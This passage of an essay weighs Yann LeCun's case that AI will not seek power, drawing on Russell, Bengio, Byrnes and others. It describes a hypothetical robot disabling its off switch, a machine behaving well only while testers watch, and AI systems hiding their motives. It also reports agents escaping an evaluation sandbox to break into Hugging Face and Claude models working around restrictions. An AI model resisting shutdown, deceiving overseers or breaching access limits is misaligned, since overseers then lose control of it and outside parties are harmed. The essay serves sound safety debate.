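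Power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Problems arise when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as when the coffee robot wants to keep going and its owner wants to stop it.

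*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has a reason to avoid human override whatever its goal is, so the argument doesn't depend on goals being random. But it concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what an agent will do without knowing the incentive's size. The coffee robot has some reason to press the button whenever there is a risk that someone will switch it off, but it presses only if the drawback of pressing is smaller than that risk.

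The strength of the incentive to seek power depends partly on how much an agent could gain. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that had a good chance of getting it, unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or their prospects were already good. Instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many parties hold power and none can hope to control everything. LeCun expects such a world. He told Fridman that many different groups will build AI systems gradually, and that "my smart AI police" will deal with "your rogue AI". If he is right, a machine will often lose more than it gains by seizing power. The behaviour of orangutans has no bearing on this forecast, which concerns how evenly AI capabilities will spread.

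## Whether designers decide what an AI wants

A machine that seeks power only as a means will seek it when power is useful for its goals. LeCun answers that engineers choose those goals and will choose obedience. His answer depends on premises 4 and 5 of his argument, that a machine has only the drives its designers give it and that they won't give it a drive to dominate.

### How LeCun would build an obedient machine

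In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun explained that he wants to replace language models with machines that plan. Such a machine starts with an estimate of the current state of the world. It uses a *world model*, learned from observation, to predict the state that would follow a possible action. It then scores the prediction against an *objective*, the quantity its designers built it to maximise or minimise. The machine compares many sequences of actions in this way and carries out the one with the best score.

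LeCun would keep the machine safe by adding *guardrails*, his word for terms in the objective that rule out or penalise unwanted behaviour. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave two examples: obey humans, and don't obey them if that would hurt other humans. A machine told to clear a blocked road quickly might evaluate pushing a parked car into a ditch, predict that this would injure the driver asleep inside, and call a tow truck instead because that option scores better.

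A pure language model produces text one fragment at a time and doesn't search through possible answers for the one that best meets an objective. Developers can have people rate its answers and then adjust it to produce more of the ones they rate highly. But LeCun told Manyika that there is always a "long tail" of prompts that the training didn't cover. This helps explain why he agrees with critics who call language models uncontrollable.

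He sounded more relaxed in Seoul in October 2026, where he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without eliminating them.

LeCun doesn't expect engineers to get the guardrails right the first time. He told Fridman that nobody will have a mathematical proof of safety. Machines will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, he said, and engineers will then correct it. He compares this to the turbojet, which became extremely reliable through decades of fine-tuning rather than through a general principle of turbojet safety. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone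 had invented one.

The comparison with engines is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect design in advance. It is a weaker guide to testing, because a faulty engine fails on the test bench whether or not anyone is watching, while a machine that plans might predict what its testers want to see and behave differently once they have gone. Engineers can still correct such a machine, but only after they notice the fault.

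### The staff who don't want the boss's job

LeCun often compares future AI systems to brilliant staff. In posts reported by Harrison Dupré, he wrote that most people have no problem leading groups of people smarter than themselves, and asked why smarter machines should be any more threatening. He told Manyika that scientists will work with AI systems much as a PhD adviser works with a student, except that the student is supposed to become independent eventually.

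The comparison shows that a boss can lead people cleverer than herself, but her staff have reasons to behave well besides a lack of ambition. They need their salaries, they care what colleagues think of them, and most would feel guilty about betraying someone who trusted them. LeCun made a similar point in 2019, writing that laws and the wish for social acceptance steer people away from bad behaviour. An AI system would have such reasons only if its training or design supplied them.

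An employee can also take control of a decision without wanting her boss's job. For example, an aide might believe so strongly in a new hospital that she hides a bad cost estimate from the minister until the contract has gone through. LeCun's comparison makes it seem unlikely that a machine would want to replace the people it works for, but it has little bearing on whether a machine would withhold information from them to get a result it wanted.

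### Facebook's clicks

Russell argued in the 2019 Facebook exchange that designers give machines the wrong objectives "all the time". His main example was social media systems that chose content to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends.

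Russell thought Facebook had proved his point by changing its objective, since it did so because the objective was wrong. He answered LeCun's remark about "unbelievably stupid" designers by saying that Facebook's platform wasn't especially smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

LeCun called the story "unremarkable". He wrote that societies constantly adjust laws and incentives when bad side effects appear, and that machines should be easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that could threaten humanity and that nobody could modify.

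Both men are partly right. The ranking system had no drive to dominate and wasn't seeking power, yet its owners came to regret what it did, so designers' good intentions are not enough. But Facebook did fix the objective, as LeCun said. It was able to because the system had no way to resist and the company could survive the mistake and learn from it. Bengio worried in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes will do more harm and leave people less time to react.

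LeCun also claimed in the exchange that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. Many people regard it as an existential threat or close to one, and nobody designed it. Fossil-fuel companies were pursuing profit, and Russell said they had outwitted the rest of humanity for decades to keep doing so. Even if climate change does not threaten human survival, it shows that a system can do vast damage that nobody intended, and that knowing about the damage may not be enough to stop it.

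### Guardrails and the coffee robot

LeCun compared a machine without guardrails to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. The earlier coffee robot example shows why guardrails may be harder to add than brakes. The robot's expected value was 0.90 if it left its owner alone and 0.99 if it disabled her. If its designers add a penalty of 0.20 for disabling a person, disabling her is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the robot leaves her alone.

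But suppose the robot can also block the off switch in a way the designers didn't think of, and would lose only 0.02 by doing so. That leaves 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, which is better than 0.90, so the robot blocks the switch. The designers can add a second penalty once they discover this, but the robot will then use whichever other method loses it the least, if there is one. To be safe, they need the robot to lose more than 0.1 if it prevents a switch-off by any method, including those they haven't imagined.

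Richard Mallah, another participant in the exchange, made the same point when he said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective. LeCun could reply that a few broad guardrails would work better than a long list of narrow ones. A rule such as "Never interfere with the off switch" would cover both of the robot's tricks. That would help a great deal, but the robot would need a reliable way to tell what counts as interfering. It would have to decide, for example, whether making coffee so good that its owner doesn't want to switch it off is a form of interference.

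Russell proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want, rather than giving it a fixed objective. It would then avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear to it. Bengio liked this approach. Unlike LeCun's, it doesn't need designers to foresee every harm, but the machine must recognise when it is unsure.

### Byrnes on the unsolved part of the design

LeCun told Bengio in 2019 that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He later outlined such a design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It includes an "intrinsic cost" module, which produces a single number measuring the machine's discomfort, and the machine acts to keep that number low over the long run. LeCun suggested this module could contain equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human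 company and in other people's joy. A separate module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that several of these drives would push the machine to escape human control. If it feels something like hunger when its battery runs low, it has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. If it is curious, it has a reason to stop depending on people for interesting things to do. LeCun proposed both drives as useful features, and neither is a wish to dominate.

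Byrnes says removing these drives would not solve the problem. A machine may need curiosity to learn, and even a wish to design a better solar cell could give it reasons to want more control. He also doubts that treating the machine well would be enough. People with no conscience get hungry and curious too, and being kind to them doesn't reliably make them kind.

LeCun hopes that the social drives will make the machine care about people, but his paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore guesses that engineers might ask people to watch video from the robot's cameras and score, for example, whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. The engineers could then train a neural network to imitate the scores and build it permanently into the module.

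A robot with this module might get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would be happy, free of pain and full of praise. Byrnes claims only that the design gives no strong reason to think the robot wouldn't do this. The scoring network would have learned from ordinary scenes and might misjudge very unusual ones. A planner that searches a huge number of possibilities for a high score will tend to find cases that the network overrates.

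LeCun suggested in 2019 that if AI systems became clever enough to defeat human attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared these systems to the second network used in training an image generator, which learns to distinguish fake pictures from real ones. Bengio replied that such judging networks tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed judging network doesn't work. His objection is similar to Byrnes's worry about the scoring network, and LeCun didn't answer Bengio in the exchange.

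Byrnes was criticising a sketch, and LeCun may have a better method in mind than the one Byrnes guessed at. Another post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. Byrnes accepts that machines could in principle have kind motives, since most humans do, but he claims that nobody yet knows what to write in the module to produce them.

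This is a more serious problem for LeCun than the claim that machines will develop drives of their own. Engineers could put every basic drive into his machine, making premise 4 true of it, and still be wrong about what it will do. His paper also conflicts with his reply to Russell. He told Russell that people must be able to change objectives quickly, but he writes in the paper that the intrinsic cost module must be immutable so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers could put a new module in the next version, but they would first have to be able to switch off the old one.

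### Competition and domestication

Even if no engineer wants a machine with a drive to dominate, competition might produce one. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection, because they differ from one another and developers copy features of the more successful ones into later systems. He expects the most selfish and power-hungry systems to win. If he is right, LeCun can't rely on machines' lack of an evolutionary past, because this selection would give them one.

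In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich answer that selection among AI systems is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, but people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. A dog that attacks people is unlikely to be bred. The result depends on who does the selecting, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, release and copy.

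Boudry and Friederich also dispute that commercial pressure must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records and partly because governments regulate them. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. But they don't think that this alone would favour selfish systems.

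Their answer supports LeCun's view that a drive to dominate is unlikely to appear by accident, but they acknowledge its limits. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so a domesticated machine is not necessarily safe. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they could "go feral", and natural selection might then favour the traits that Hendrycks fears.

Breeders also get the traits they select for, which may not be quite the traits they want. AI companies want systems that finish difficult tasks, and a system that looks for a way round every obstacle will finish more of them. Selecting for this could favour systems that treat restrictions as obstacles too, without making any of them eager to dominate. Boudry and Friederich deliberately don't cover power sought as a means to other goals, so their argument doesn't rule this out.

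A clever system might also hide its motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do that, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply if the question is where a drive to dominate would come from. But a system could hide its motives to protect any goal that its developers would want to change, including an unselfish one.

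### Ambition learned from human writing

Language models might acquire something like human drives more directly, by learning from what humans have written. LeCun told Fridman that the text used to train such a model would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. That text includes the memoirs of generals, advice on office politics and many stories about people who betray their friends for power. A model learns to predict this text, so it has to learn how ambitious people talk and act.

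A language model didn't evolve, but it learns from records left by an evolved species. It can therefore imitate ambitious behaviour even if nobody hardwired ambition into it.

A language model could imitate ambition without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing tyrant without wanting power. Human writing is also full of loyal friends, patient nurses and people who turn down promotions, so a model could just as well pick up their habits. Developers then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant, but this training may not cover every situation, a weakness LeCun sees in language models generally.

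LeCun's design would put an AI's motives in a separate module from its world model. The world model would need detailed information about human ambition to predict what people will do, but the machine could use that information to predict a tyrant's behaviour without adopting a tyrant's goals. A language model has no such division, because the network that learned how people behave also produces the model's behaviour. If engineers could build LeCun's machine and keep the two parts separate, premise 4 would be much more plausible for it than for any chatbot.

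### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

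This looks like an instrumental goal, since knowing how a test is scored is useful to anyone who wants to do well in it. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted to rank above people or control them for its own sake. They did seek power in the broad sense, by gaining access to computers that were not theirs to use. It was a small-scale version of what Russell had described, though motives are hard to establish and METR was cautious about them.

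Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

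These cases don't point to a drive to dominate either. Some may show an instrumental goal, if Claude got around a restriction because it was in the way of a task. Others may show neither a drive to dominate nor an instrumental goal, since a model that has learned to keep trying could do the same thing without planning to gain control. The difference hardly matters to the people running the websites, but it matters for predicting what a more capable model would do. A model that is only persistent might stop when the task ends, while one that understands that control is useful could seek it in many other situations.

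LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents had only followed their instructions, and he called the *sandboxes*, the isolated environments that should have contained them, "leaky and horribly designed". He blamed poor human oversight, called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

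He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented much of this. But his explanation doesn't support premise 5. If the agents did what people had asked, then people gave powerful systems a task without the necessary guardrails, which is what Russell said designers do. If nobody had asked them to break into another company's computers, they adopted a goal that their designers hadn't chosen. In either case, the agents caused trouble without a drive to dominate.

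LeCun had more faith in developers in 2023, when he said that people "are not stupid enough" to give infinite power to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023). The incidents don't strictly refute this, since OpenAI was testing its agents and hadn't given them anything like infinite power. But the testing caused the harm, and by LeCun's own account the sandboxes were badly built. His criticism of the leading AI companies is hard to reconcile with confidence that designers will get the guardrails right.

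LeCun's best defence is that these agents ran on language models, not the planning machines he wants to build, so their failures aren't evidence that his design would fail. But they show that companies will deploy systems he considers uncontrollable while the safer alternative is still being developed.
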